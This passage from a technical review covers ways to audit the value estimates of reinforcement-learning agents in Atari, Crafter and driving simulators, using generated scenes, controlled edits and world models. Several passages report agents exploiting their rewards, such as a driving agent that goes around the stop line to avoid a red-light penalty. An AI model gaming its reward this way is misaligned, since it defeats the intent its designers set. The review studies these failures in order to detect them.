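| Rebuilt by an ordinary autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Rebuilt with saliency-weighted pixels only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Rebuilt by the full generator | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong, the ordinary autoencoder usually left out the ball and the agent lost badly, while the full generator brought the score back to 14. In Q*bert, the agent scored less than half its normal score even with the full generator. That generator omits or distorts something the agent needs, so a search through it would use defective scenes. The team reports this test for three games but not for the driving simulator, where an auditor could run it by counting collisions.

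The team also checked whether the generator merely copies its training frames. They compared each generated scene with the most similar training frame and counted a pixel as different if its value differed by at least 25%. Of the generated scenes, 73% differed from their nearest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels, and 16% in more than three tenths. This suggests that the generator does more than copy, but a different building or a shifted kerb also changes many pixels, so the test doesn't show whether it can produce kinds of events missing from its training data.

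The method produced reasonable images even for Montezuma's Revenge, a game the agent had not learned to play in any meaningful way, so good-looking images are not evidence of a good agent.

### A flaw found in a submarine game

The clearest finding from the games comes from Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Rupprecht and colleagues generated scenes that maximized the value of each action. Oxygen was low or very low in many of the scenes for every action, although this should have been common only for the action that moves the submarine up, the only sensible choice when oxygen is low.

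They concluded that the agent had not learned why it needed to surface. In several more games, it died mainly from suffocation rather than collisions with enemies. They acknowledge that someone could have found the same flaw in the 10,000 recorded frames, but looking at a handful of generated ones was much easier.

This evidence has an advantage over the driving result because the oxygen meter appeared in the pictures, which shows that the generator could draw it. The suspicion came from the situations in which the meter appeared. The team also generated scenes with a large gap for a Seaquest agent trained with ACKTR, an actor-critic algorithm. These scenes showed low oxygen or nearby enemies, so the method is not limited to DQN.

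### Two experiments in a driving simulator

In the first driving experiment, Rupprecht and colleagues trained an A2C agent to drive fast without swerving or hitting pedestrians crossing the road. Its input was a sequence of eight frames, each with a depth map, a greyscale image and a segmentation map, which colours every pixel by the type of object it belongs to. The team then searched for scenes that would make the agent brake. Moving cars and people appeared prominently, as they should, but one of the three scenes shown was an empty road.

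They took this as a sign that the agent brakes unnecessarily, a familiar fault in driving agents. The evidence is weak, because the picture shows only the segmentation map from the first of the eight frames, and the cause of the braking could be in a later frame or in the depth map. They also report no test drives that measure how often the agent brakes on empty roads.

For the second experiment, the team trained an agent on segmentation maps alone, four frames at a time, among "reasonable pedestrians", who crossed at traffic lights or when no car was coming. The team chose them to imitate real recordings, in which people seldom run out in front of cars. A search for low-value scenes produced 16 pictures. They contained other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The team concluded that the agent did not recognize how serious it is to hit a pedestrian.

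They then put the agent among "distracted pedestrians", who looked at their phones and crossed without watching for traffic, and the agent ran into them. The team gives no collision rate for either environment, so the size of the problem is unknown.

The preprint also does not explain how the low-value target, T⁻, was calculated. T⁻ needs a value for every action, but an A2C critic estimates only the state value V. If the 16 scenes were generated by minimizing V, they have a low expected return, as the preprint describes. If the formula used the policy's action scores instead, the scenes would have a different meaning, because those scores show which actions the policy favors and do not estimate the return. An auditor repeating the experiment on an A2C agent should minimize V.

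### Whether a missing pedestrian is evidence

The collisions show that the agent was unsafe among distracted pedestrians, but not that the 16 pictures were a good reason to suspect this. The team had trained the agent only among careful pedestrians, so a checklist like the one in the second section would have raised the same suspicion without any pictures.

The collisions also do not show what the agent had failed to learn. It may never have learned that hitting a person is bad, because it rarely or never hit one in training. It may also have learned to expect pedestrians to wait for it, because all those it had met did. And as with any unremarkable value estimate, the critic may not rate a scene low if it predicts that the agent will stop in time.

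The auditor first has to rule out the possibility that the generator could not produce near-collisions with pedestrians. It was trained on frames recorded in the agent's own environment, where pedestrians stayed out of the way of cars, so those frames would have contained few such scenes, if any. The search can only return scenes the generator can produce, so it might never have found a near-collision even if the critic gave such scenes the lowest value of all.

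#### Generators that leave out people

Image generators can leave out whole types of object. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to draw images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They used a segmentation network to label each pixel as one of 336 types of object, then compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones. A generator trained on pictures of churches drew too few people, cars and fences.

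To see what happened to the missing objects, Bau and colleagues took real photographs and searched for the closest image the generator could make to each one. The generator left out the people in the photographs, rather than drawing them blurred or misshapen, and filled the space with plausible background. Someone looking only at the generated images would see no sign that anything was missing.

Better generators had the same fault to a lesser degree. The team summarized the differences in object statistics as a single distance, which was 428 for an older generator of bedroom pictures and 23 for StyleGAN, the best of the three they tested. Two samples of real bedrooms were about 6 apart. Yet StyleGAN also drew too few people, so a generator with a good overall score can still draw a particular type of object too rarely.

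These results come from GANs trained on pictures of buildings and rooms, and a variational autoencoder trained on road scenes could behave differently. But it could also leave out a small pedestrian, as happened with the ball in Pong, for a different reason than a GAN would.

#### When the agent's blindness spreads to the generator

Saliency weighting solved the problem in Pong because the ball affected the agent's choice of action. It could have the opposite effect on a pedestrian who barely affects that choice, because the pedestrian's pixels would get almost no weight and the generator could blur or omit the person with little increase in its loss. The agent term wouldn't prevent this either, because removing the pedestrian would barely change the agent's output.

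An absent pedestrian could then still be a sign that the agent ignores pedestrians, but the absence would result from the generator's training and reveal nothing about the critic. In an A2C agent, the weights come from the policy, so the generator might fail to draw a pedestrian whom the policy ignores even if the critic responds strongly to that pedestrian.

The test with reconstructed frames cannot detect this fault, because an agent that ignores pedestrians drives the same way when the generator removes them. A perfect score means that the generator preserves what the agent uses, but the auditor also needs it to preserve anything the agent should use but ignores.

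#### What sixteen scenes can show

Sixteen pictures are too few to show that a type of scene is absent. If a fraction p of all the scenes the search could return show an imminent collision with a pedestrian, the chance of seeing none in n independent scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with seeing none:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For n = 16, this limit is 17%, so as many as one in six low-value scenes could involve a pedestrian and the team might still have seen none. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 scenes, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. These numbers hold only if the scenes are independent. Searches from different starting points can end in much the same place, in which case the auditor needs more scenes.

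Doubt about whether the generator can draw pedestrian collisions weakens the evidence far more than the small sample does. Suppose the generator can draw them, and that a fifth of the scenes the search produces would show one if the critic accounts for pedestrians, and none would if it ignores them. If the critic accounts for pedestrians, the chance of seeing no such collisions in 16 scenes is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. Seeing none is then about 36 times as likely if the critic ignores pedestrians, which is strong evidence that it does.

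If there is a 50% chance that the generator can't draw the scene at all, the chance of seeing no such scenes with an aware critic rises to 51%. That result is then only about twice as likely with an unaware critic. Generating thousands more pictures would not help, because the ratio can't exceed 2.

### Showing that the generator can draw the scene

An auditor can remove this doubt by taking a scene with a known hazard and testing whether the generator can reproduce it.

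1. Build the scene in the simulator, with a pedestrian stepping into the lane at a distance where the car can barely stop.
2. Encode and decode it. Then adjust the code to bring the reconstruction as close to the original as possible, in case the encoder was at fault.
3. Check that the pedestrian is still there, in the right place and at the right size. With segmentation maps, the auditor can count the pixels.
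4. Read the critic on both the original and the reconstruction. A large difference means that the generator has changed something that affects the critic.
5. Calculate E for the reconstruction and compare it with E for the scenes that the search returned.

The last step can show why the search did not return such a scene by itself.

| Result for the known pedestrian scene | Likely reason the search did not return it |
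|---|---|
| The pedestrian disappears in the reconstruction | The generator cannot draw it |
| The pedestrian remains, and E is lower than for the returned scenes | The search got stuck before reaching it |
| The pedestrian remains, and E is higher because of R | The penalty on unusual codes kept the search away |
| The pedestrian remains, and E is higher because of T | The agent's critic rates the scene better than those returned |

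Only the last row reveals something about the critic.

Finding a close match is harder with other generators. Bau and colleagues could not reliably recover the code for a 15-layer GAN, so they searched for the input to its later layers instead. Those layers can draw everything the whole generator can, and possibly more, so if they can't reproduce a pedestrian, the whole generator can't either. Their success doesn't show that the whole generator can draw one, though. To prove that, an auditor has to find a code from which the whole generator produces a pedestrian.

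If the pedestrian disappears, the auditor can train a new generator on frames that include dangerous crossings, with extra weight on pedestrian pixels whether or not the agent attends to them. The agent doesn't change, so this requires little more than recording the frames and a few hours of computing. A second search using the new generator would be a fair test.

By this point, the auditor already has a scene with a pedestrian in front of the car and can check the critic's value estimate for it directly. This is quicker and more convincing than a search when someone has already thought of the hazard. A search is mainly useful for finding hazards that nobody has thought of, and the best way to spot them is to look at what appears in the pictures, as with the oxygen meter.

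### Newer generators and other search signals

Diffusion models can now produce far more realistic road scenes than the 2019 generator. They start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until an image, a video or a set of vehicle movements remains. In principle, an auditor could steer each step towards a scene that the audited agent gives a low value. No driving work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to steer a diffusion or video model with the agent's value estimates.

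A critic has learned to rate finished scenes, but steering has to begin while the scene is still mostly noise. The usual reward estimates are least accurate at this stage, when the coarse structure of the image forms. In a road scene, that structure might include whether there is a pedestrian. *VaLoP* (2026), a method for steering image generators and robot policies by estimated reward, addresses this problem by evaluating the reward one step ahead, where there is less noise, and using the result to correct the current step. It improved both the images and the success rates of simulated robots, but its experiments do not include driving scenes.

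Driving researchers mostly steer their scene generators with something other than the agent's value estimates. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses hand-written formulas to push a chosen vehicle towards dangerous behaviour, and treats the planner under test as a black box. *SafeGen* (2026) produces camera video from a description of how the scene should end. A vision-language model picks the moment in an ordinary drive when a catastrophe is most likely, the system adds a vulnerable road user to that frame, and a video model fills in the frames between the ordinary start and the dangerous end. An auditor could show such a video to a camera-based critic, knowing that the road user was added deliberately.

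#### Searching for collisions instead of low values

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to the 2019 search. The researchers also follow gradients through the tested system's own network, but they search for collisions. The planners they tested turn camera images into a driving path. Running the search through a video generator would have taken roughly 4,300 hours of GPU time for 50 scenes, even without calculating gradients, so they copied the part of each planner that chooses the path and trained a small adapter to feed it the positions of road users, lanes and the ego vehicle directly.

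The search adjusts the acceleration and steering of one other vehicle so that it meets the ego vehicle on the planner's predicted path. The search took about 30 hours of processor time per planner. Seyam and colleagues then turned only the 50 selected scenes into video, which took another 70 hours.

This approach does not depend on what a critic has learned, so it can find a blind spot that value-guided search would miss. If the agent has a critic, the auditor could first search for collisions and then pick out those the critic failed to predict, where its estimate stayed high until shortly before impact.

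Seyam and colleagues found that a single optimized attack tends to rediscover the same failure, so they sort the attacks into a grid of 25 cells by angle of approach and time gap at the point of contact, and keep the closest encounter in each cell. An auditor could do the same with low-value scenes, sorting them by the type of road user involved, and would then notice if the search had found none with pedestrians.

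The other improvement is a check that the car could have escaped. The team rejects a scene if no path keeps the car at least 4 metres from the attacker after a one-second reaction delay, which ruled out 15% of the attacks. This filter is especially important for the T⁻ target, because that target favours accidents that are already unavoidable.

The scenes also appear to be specific to the planner they were generated against. On a benchmark of simulated near-accidents, retraining the planner DiffusionDrive on 50 scenes generated against it reduced its collision rate by 18.3 percentage points, from 37.5% to 19.2%. Retraining it on scenes generated against another planner, SparseDrive, reduced the rate by only 6.7 points. An auditor therefore can't assume that one agent's low-value scenes will reveal another's weaknesses.

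The search moves only vehicles, so it could not have found the distracted pedestrians. But it represents a scene as a list of positions, so objects can't fade into the background as they can with an image generator.

#### Critics that belong to the scene generator

Some systems guide scene generation with a learned critic that is separate from the driving agent. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate how close the ego vehicle is to a collision. Much like an ordinary critic, the network learns from what happens one step later, but only collisions count. Other vehicles in CARLA then learn to raise this risk while leaving the ego vehicle a physically possible way to avoid a collision. The resulting scenes caused a collision in 89% of runs, compared with 83% for the best of the seven other methods.

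Those averages come from three simple agents that receive only four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, forward speed, turning speed and whether a vehicle is in front. Many of the collisions may result from what the agents could not observe. In a separate test on left turns, agents with these inputs crashed in 57% to 88% of the scenes, while TransFuser, an agent that uses raw sensor data, crashed in 16%.

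An earlier system, *FREA* (2024), uses a value network trained in advance on recorded data to judge whether the ego vehicle can still avoid failure. Its estimates were unstable, mainly because of the small amount of data, according to the paper. In both systems, a low-risk scene may result from a gap in the generator's critic, so neither critic can substitute for the agent's own.

#### Searching for errors in the value estimate

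Value estimates already guide the choice of scenes in training. Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, generate traffic scenes at random, keep those with a high score and then change them slightly, for example by adding a vehicle or moving the agent's destination. The score measures how much better the drive went than the critic had predicted. It builds on the temporal-difference error δ at each step:

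$$U=\frac1T\sum_t\max\Big(0,\;\sum_{k\ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k\Big)$$

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later errors. The score suits training because it favours scenes in which the agent can still improve. An auditor looking for overlooked hazards needs the opposite sign, so that the score is high when the drive went worse than predicted:

$$U_{\text{audit}}=\frac1T\sum_t\max\Big(0,\;-\sum_{k\ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k\Big)$$

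Such a search would have a good chance of revealing that an agent runs into distracted pedestrians, because each collision would be a much worse outcome than the critic predicted. However, it needs a simulated drive for every candidate scene, and one drive may be unrepresentative. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* cites evidence that related scores become noisy when rewards are rare, as they are when most of the reward comes from reaching a goal or having a collision. An auditor could reduce the noise by averaging several drives from each scene.

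A simulator draws its objects reliably, but it can still leave out a type of hazard. Abouelazm and colleagues place road users and obstacles, such as vehicles, motorcycles, parked cars and trash containers, at points along the road. If the list of permitted objects has no pedestrians, the search will never return a scene with one, however the critic would rate it. An auditor can easily find this gap by reading the list.

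## Changing one thing in a scene and comparing the estimates

In a controlled edit, the auditor copies a scene, changes one element, such as the colour of a traffic light, and compares the critic's value estimates for the two versions. Since everything else is identical, any difference between the estimates comes from the edit.

A single pair of scenes is weak evidence, because a critic's estimate can change in the right direction by chance. Naderi and colleagues therefore made such comparisons on thousands of scenes. Their agent plays the survival game Crafter, but the same test design applies to driving.

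### Expected orderings in Crafter

In Crafter, the agent gathers materials, builds tools from them and eventually looks for diamonds. Each of 22 achievements earns 1 point the first time, and every health point gained or lost adds or subtracts 0.1. The team trained an agent with PPO, took a copy of it after 10 billion steps and recorded 10,000 games. The test then has four steps:

1. Select recorded scenes that share a property, such as a diamond in front of the agent.
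2. Make copies of each scene that differ only in the element of interest.
3. Use the rules of the game to decide how the copies should rank by value. This ranking is the expected ordering.
4. Read the critic on every copy, and count the share of scenes in which its estimates follow the ranking.

The agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. For each diamond scene, the team made four versions, with only the diamond, only the pickaxe, both, or neither, and expected the version with both to have the highest value. They left out scenes in which the agent carried enough material to build a new pickaxe, because losing the pickaxe would hardly matter. This removed only 21 diamond scenes but about a third of the scenes in a similar test with iron, which requires a stone pickaxe.

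| Test | Expected ordering | Scenes | Critic agreed | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond and iron pickaxe above the other three versions | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron | Iron and stone pickaxe above the other three versions | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| Plant | Ripe plant above unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |

The Crafter critic scores far above the chance rates, which are for a critic that ranks the versions at random. But a critic could beat chance without having learned that the diamond requires the pickaxe. If it added 0.5 points for any visible diamond and 0.2 points for any iron pickaxe, it would rank the version with both first every time and score 100%.

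To test for the connection itself, an auditor can compare differences. The diamond should add more value when the agent has the pickaxe than when it doesn't:

$$\big[V(\text{diamond, pickaxe})-V(\text{pickaxe only})\big]-\big[V(\text{diamond only})-V(\text{neither})\big]>0$$

For the imaginary critic, this expression is exactly zero. Naderi and colleagues did not report it for diamonds, but they made this kind of comparison for water and food. They measured how much a visible water source raised the estimate, and expected the increase to be largest when the agent was both thirsty and low on health. This held in about 82% of 9,473 scenes, and the equivalent prediction for food held in about 83% of 9,692.

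The team also repeated the achievement tests on copies of the agent from earlier in training. The critic got an ordering right more often as the agent began to succeed at the corresponding task. An auditor with several training checkpoints could use this to find when an agent learned about a hazard, or whether later training made it forget.

#### The inventory shortcut

The critic's estimates start high in each game and fall to almost zero, which makes sense because each achievement gives a reward only once. But the agent has no memory, so the critic must be using some other sign of how much reward is left. Naderi and colleagues suspected that it used the inventory, the list of items the agent is carrying.

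In one experiment, researchers took a scene from 20% of the way through each game and another from 80%, then swapped their inventories. In 89.1% of 10,000 pairs, the critic's estimates for both scenes were lower with the late inventory than with the early one. The expected rate would be 25% if the late inventory raised or lowered each estimate at random, and 50% if it moved both estimates in the same random direction.

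The critic can treat an extra item in the agent's inventory as a sign that less reward remains. This shortcut works well in normal play but can make a test misleading. The agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, yet the critic usually gives a scene with stone a lower estimate when the agent has the pickaxe. The critic might have learned what the pickaxe is for and still fail a test that expects a higher estimate with it.

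The Tartu driving agents that Sisask and colleagues trained receive the number of waypoints left on their route and earn a reward for each one they pass. A critic's estimate could reasonably fall as that number falls, because less reward remains. If an edit moves the car both past a waypoint and closer to a pedestrian, the auditor can't tell which change lowered the estimate.

The Crafter estimates also helped explain why the agent walked into lava, which ends the game without a penalty, in 69% of the recorded games. Just before this, the critic's estimate was negative in about 72% of cases, meaning it predicted a net loss from playing on. When the team trained another agent with a 2-point penalty for dying, the behaviour disappeared.

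#### Limits of the Crafter results

The team replaced diamonds with stone. Stone blocks the agent's path as a diamond does, but the agent can also mine it, so the replacement isn't neutral. The unripe plant has a similar problem because it may ripen later and still be worth something.

The achievement scenes come from just before the agent succeeded. They show that the critic recognizes a diamond within reach in games that were going well, but not whether it recognizes one across the map. An equivalent driving test would use only scenes in which the car then stopped safely, and would miss the more important ones in which it didn't.

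All the main results come from one training run, and an agent trained with a different random seed might have learned something else. The confidence interval for the diamond test, 94.9% to 96.3%, accounts for the choice of scenes but not for variation between agents.

Software testers know the underlying idea as metamorphic testing, and use it when nobody can say what the correct output is. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies, defines a metamorphic relation as a rule of this form:

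$$r_i(x,y)\;\Rightarrow\;r_o\big(P(x),P(y)\big)$$

If inputs x and y are related in one specified way, the program's outputs P(x) and P(y) must be related in another. Nobody knows the exact value of a junction with a red light, but people can often tell which of two junctions should have the lower value. A correct program must satisfy every valid relation, although satisfying them doesn't prove it correct.

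### A protocol for driving

The proposed protocol below tests whether a driving critic's value estimates fall in the expected order. The estimates shown are invented to illustrate what different critics would do. The auditor should first check the critic against rollouts, because a critic whose estimates barely vary could fail every test even if the policy drives well.

#### Light colour and lane

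An agent that has learned to stop at red lights must also have learned which lights apply to it. The auditor can test both by changing a light from green to red in two scenes, one where the light governs the ego vehicle's lane and one where it governs only the adjacent turning lane. The estimated value should fall only in the first scene.

| What the critic responds to | Green, ego lane | Red, ego lane | Green, other lane | Red, other lane | Difference between the two falls |
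|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red light in its own lane | 20 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Any red light | 20 | 17 | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| No lights | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

If the auditor changed only the light in the ego lane, they could not tell the critics in the top two rows apart. The junction should be empty to rule out an effect of expected cross traffic.

This edit is easy for agents that read a map. In *DriveZero*, each map segment has an entry that marks its light as red, yellow, green or unknown, so the auditor only has to change that entry on one segment or its neighbour. Comparing the *DriveZero* agents with and without a red-light reward would help check the test itself. Changing the light to red at an empty junction should clearly lower the estimate for the agent with the reward and barely lower it for the other. If the estimate falls equally for both, the test is measuring something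 other than the effect of that reward.

The auditor should then repeat the test with the oncoming lane free and again with a queue of cars blocking it. An agent that has learned the Tartu trick of driving around the stop line loses little at a red light when the oncoming lane is free. If turning the light red lowers the estimate only when that lane is blocked, the agent has learned to avoid the penalty rather than obey the light.

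#### A pedestrian and a harmless object

The auditor can move a pedestrian in steps from the far side of the pavement to the kerb, the edge of the lane and the middle of the lane, keeping Everything else in the scene the same. The estimate should be lowest when the pedestrian is in the middle of the lane if the car can't stop in time. Differences between positions on the pavement may be small, and are better left out of the expected ordering unless the reward gives a reason to include them.

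The estimate might also change just because something small has moved. To check this, the auditor needs a control object of the same size that makes no difference to safe driving. For a camera-based agent, this could be a flat patch of paint that appears in the lane. But if an agent receives pedestrians as unlabelled boxes, as the Tartu agent does, a harmless box in the lane would be the same input as a pedestrian standing still. The control for such an agent should be a box of the same size that moves the same distance on the pavement, away from the road.

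The closest driving study to this protocol shows how much a control can change the conclusion. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed pedestrians from real camera images and compared the paths that six driving systems planned before and after. As a control, they darkened the same images to look like night, which should not change where the car needs to go. For all six systems, removing the pedestrian affected the planned path less than darkening the image did, with 0.23 to 0.47 times the effect.

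Without the control, many of these changes would have looked like reactions to the pedestrian. The changes also did not consistently give the car more clearance. In a second set of images, the pedestrian's presence moved the path by at least half a metre, and by more than the lighting did, in 121 cases. The car had more clearance in 43 of these cases and less in 42.

Darkening the image is a demanding control because it changes every pixel, while removing a pedestrian changes only a small patch. Removing another object of the same size would be a fairer control. The study also measures planned paths instead of value estimates, and a critic's estimate might change in response to a hazard that doesn't affect the path.

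#### Speed and distance

A pedestrian in the lane is more dangerous to a fast car nearby than to a slow one far away. Yang and colleagues measure this by the braking needed to stop 2 metres short of the person. At speed v and distance d, the formula for distances above 2.5 metres is

$$a=\frac{v^2}{2(d-2)}$$

| Speed | Pedestrian 12 m ahead | Pedestrian 27 m ahead | Pedestrian 52 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
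| 5 m/s | 1.3 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | 5.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | 11.3 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² |

If the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared and stays in its lane, it is certain to collide only in the bottom left scene. The critic's estimate should drop sharply there, and much less in scenes where gentle braking is enough. Higher speed can also raise the value by itself, because the car makes faster progress. The auditor should therefore build each scene with and without the pedestrian and compare how much the pedestrian lowers the estimate.

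Yang and colleagues also changed the speed, because the recorded car was standing still in most of their second set of images. They replayed each image with input speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second. This gave 787 cases in which the path planned without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. In only 15 of them did including the pedestrian move the path by at least half a metre and add at least that much clearance.

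If the auditor edits only the image, the agent's other inputs may still describe the original scene. Many agents also receive the car's recent movements, and a recorded car may already be slowing down for the pedestrian whom the auditor removes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) measured the sources of variation in a camera-based planner's internal signals. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation, and its combinations with the route and the car's past movement accounted for another 18.5%. The rest came from the route and past movement without the image.

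#### Changing the penalty instead of the scene

If an agent receives its reward weights as inputs, an auditor can change a weight and keep the scene the same. The Tartu agents, for example, accept a red-light penalty w from 0 to 1, so the auditor can show one of them the same red light with several penalties and plot the estimates.

For an agent that already drives as well as possible for each penalty, the slope of this curve has a simple meaning:

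$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial w}\approx -N(s)$$

N(s) is the average number of times the agent will cross a red line starting from scene s, with later crossings counted less. If the agent is going to stop, N(s) is zero and the estimate does not depend on the penalty, so a flat curve can be a good sign.

Suppose driving on is worth 10 points before the penalty, waiting for green is worth 9.5, and going around the line through an empty oncoming lane loses no points.

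| Red-light penalty | Car can still stop | Too late to stop | Oncoming lane free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.25 | 9.75 | 9.75 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

When the car can still stop, the estimate falls until waiting becomes the better choice and then stays level, but when it is too late to stop, the estimate keeps falling. In the last column, the estimate is flat from the start, which could mean that the agent has found the loophole or that its critic's estimate does not depend on the light. Blocking the oncoming lane would distinguish between these two explanations.

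Sisask and colleagues saw a similar levelling-off in their agents' behaviour with another penalty, the one for leaving the road. Agents with a very low penalty left the road more often, but the rate no longer changed above a weight of about 0.25.

Details of the simulator can distort the curve. In the Tartu system, a collision with another vehicle ends the drive only if the collision penalty's weight is at least 0.5, so the estimate may jump at 0.5 for reasons unrelated to the size of the penalty. Rowe and colleagues stop a car where it is after it runs a red light. It can then make no further progress, so running the light would lower its total reward even with a weight of zero.

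#### How many scenes to test

Choosing at random gets about half of two-way comparisons right. With 100 scenes, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a success rate of 60% is weak evidence of learning. Scenes from the same drive are often almost identical, so they shouldn't count separately. For most of their tests, Naderi and colleagues used at most one scene per game.

The success rate also ignores the size of each difference. A critic that lowers its estimate by 0.001 points for a person in the road passes as easily as one that lowers it by 10. The auditor should report the typical difference next to the success rate and compare that difference with the critic's error in rollouts.

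Yang and colleagues estimated how many images their tests needed. Fourteen were enough to show that lighting affected every system more than the pedestrian did. Testing whether seeing the pedestrian made the path safer took between 57 and 1,326 images for five of the six systems, because only some of the images required a reaction.

### Ways to make the edit

The best method depends on what the agent takes as input.

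| Method | Suitable agents | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a simulator's object list | Those that read positions and map data | Exact and almost free | The agent may never receive the changed object |
| Rendering the scene again | Camera-based agents trained in simulation | Shadows and hidden areas change correctly | Images may look unlike real roads |
| Editing a photograph | Camera-based agents trained on real images | Real scenes | Traces of the edit may affect the estimate |
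| Generating video with a world model | Camera-based agents that use several frames | Shows what happens next | The video may lose the hazard |

Edited photographs need checking. *SparseWAM* (2026), a study of a driving model, used an image generator to remove the vehicle ahead, insert a pedestrian, or change the conditions to night or rain. It used 400 pairs of images for each kind of edit. The paper warns that such edits "can fail silently", for example by leaving part of the vehicle visible or altering the road. Human reviewers rejected 1.82% of the first attempts.

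Yang and colleagues used an object detector for the same purpose. It found the pedestrian in every original image and still found one in 8.5% of the images after removal. They also pasted patches of generated background onto empty road to see whether the patches themselves affected the planned path. The patches had 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. An auditor could run the same test with a critic and ignore any difference in value no larger than what an empty patch can produce.

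An edit should also fit the scene. A pedestrian floating above a motorway might change the estimate a great deal, but only because the critic's training data contained nothing like it. Gagvani and colleagues used a detector to list what was in the image, then had a vision-language model write the editing instructions, so that, for example, a pedestrian would appear only where there was a crosswalk.

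### When generated video loses the hazard

An auditor may want to know what would have happened in a recorded drive if the car had braked. Driving world models can generate video for a chosen path, but *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the video often leaves out the event that made the drive interesting.

The reason is what the model receives. Suppose that a car pulled out of a side street two seconds into a recording. The model gets the video from before that moment, H, and the new path, a′. It does not get the rest of the recording, F⁺, which is the only part that shows the car pulling out. The model therefore generates one plausible future out of many, while the auditor wanted this particular drive with a different action:

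$$\underbrace{p(Y\mid H,a')}_{\text{what the model generates}}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\underbrace{p(Y_{a'}\mid H,F^{+})}_{\text{what the auditor asked for}}$$

Y is the video that follows, and Y_{a′} is the video that would have followed in the same drive if the car had taken the new path.

#### Measuring the loss

Nobody can record the same real drive twice with different actions, so Zhang and colleagues used the CARLA simulator. They built 186 cases in which another vehicle emerged from a side street, cut in or braked ahead. For each case, they recorded three drives: the original, one with the same event but the ego vehicle on a different path, and one on that new path without the event.

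Their main score, the recovered fraction, measures which of the last two videos the generated one resembles more. A score of 1 means it matches the video with the event, 0 means it matches the one without, and 0.5 means it is equally similar to both. They tested two world models, Vista and DrivingWorld.

| | Vista, direct | Vista, corrected | DrivingWorld, direct | DrivingWorld, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
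| Vehicle from a side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Vehicle cutting in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Vehicle ahead braking | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

The direct videos were worst when the vehicle emerged from a side street, which the earlier frames gave the model no way to predict.

To make the correction, the team estimated the distance of every pixel in the rest of the recording, turned the pixels into points in space, and projected those points into the view the camera would have had on the new path. The world model then filled in the areas that the recording didn't show. Most of the improvement came from the projected pixels. On Vista, projection alone raised the score from 0.38 to 0.68, and the later steps mainly made the picture cleaner.

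The score doesn't show whether the generated event is the right one. When the team copied pixels from a different recording with a similar event, Vista still scored 0.62, although the picture was much further from the correct one. The comparison also covers only one second, the other vehicles follow scripts, and both models were given simulator images unlike their training data. The team collected only ten cases with pedestrians, too few to report separately.

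#### How a lost hazard misleads an audit

Suppose an auditor generates a video in which the car brakes, and the critic's estimate at the end is higher than in the original recording. The critic may have learned the benefit of braking, but if the other car never pulled out in the generated video, the estimate may be higher only because there was no danger left.

The auditor can run a detector on both videos to check that the hazard appears in each. If the critic estimates action values, the auditor doesn't need a video and can compare the values of braking and continuing in the original scene. The correction helps with recorded drives, but it can't add anything that nobody recorded, such as a new pedestrian.

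World models can also fail to show the chosen action. In *Is Energy Guidance All You Need?*, Su, Diermeyer and Lienkamp (2026) used a model that generates a planned path and a video together, and steered the path towards a braking target. Over 35 clips, the path ended an average of 1.3 metres from the target, compared with 13.6 metres without steering, but the movement in the video changed by at most about 2%. An auditor who trusted the path would believe that the car had braked, but the critic would be given a video in which the car drove on.

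Accuracy tends to fall further when the action is unusual. In *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Bae and Kim (2026) tested models that predict a three-dimensional grid of what occupies the space around the car. They replaced the recorded path with alternatives that were common, rare or almost absent in the training data. The table gives the overlap between the predicted and correct grids, out of 100.

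| Method | Common paths | Rare paths | Paths outside the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOME | 23.15 | 11.78 | 7.91 |
| I²-World | 34.79 | 32.20 | 23.14 |
| ReCast, the new model in the paper | 37.79 | 34.64 | 31.13 |
| Last observed grid, shifted to the new position | 36.24 | 35.58 | 35.85 |

The last method involves no learning, yet it beats every model on the unusual paths. The test favours it somewhat, because Bae and Kim also built the correct grids by shifting the recorded future to the new position, so other road users never react. Even so, the learned models' drop in performance is a concern because audits often examine emergency braking or swerving, which ordinary recorded driving seldom contains.

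### Crediting the estimate to objects

An older method divides the value estimate among the objects in a scene without changing the scene. In 2020, researchers applied it to an agent trained with PPO to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, so the value estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will reach it.

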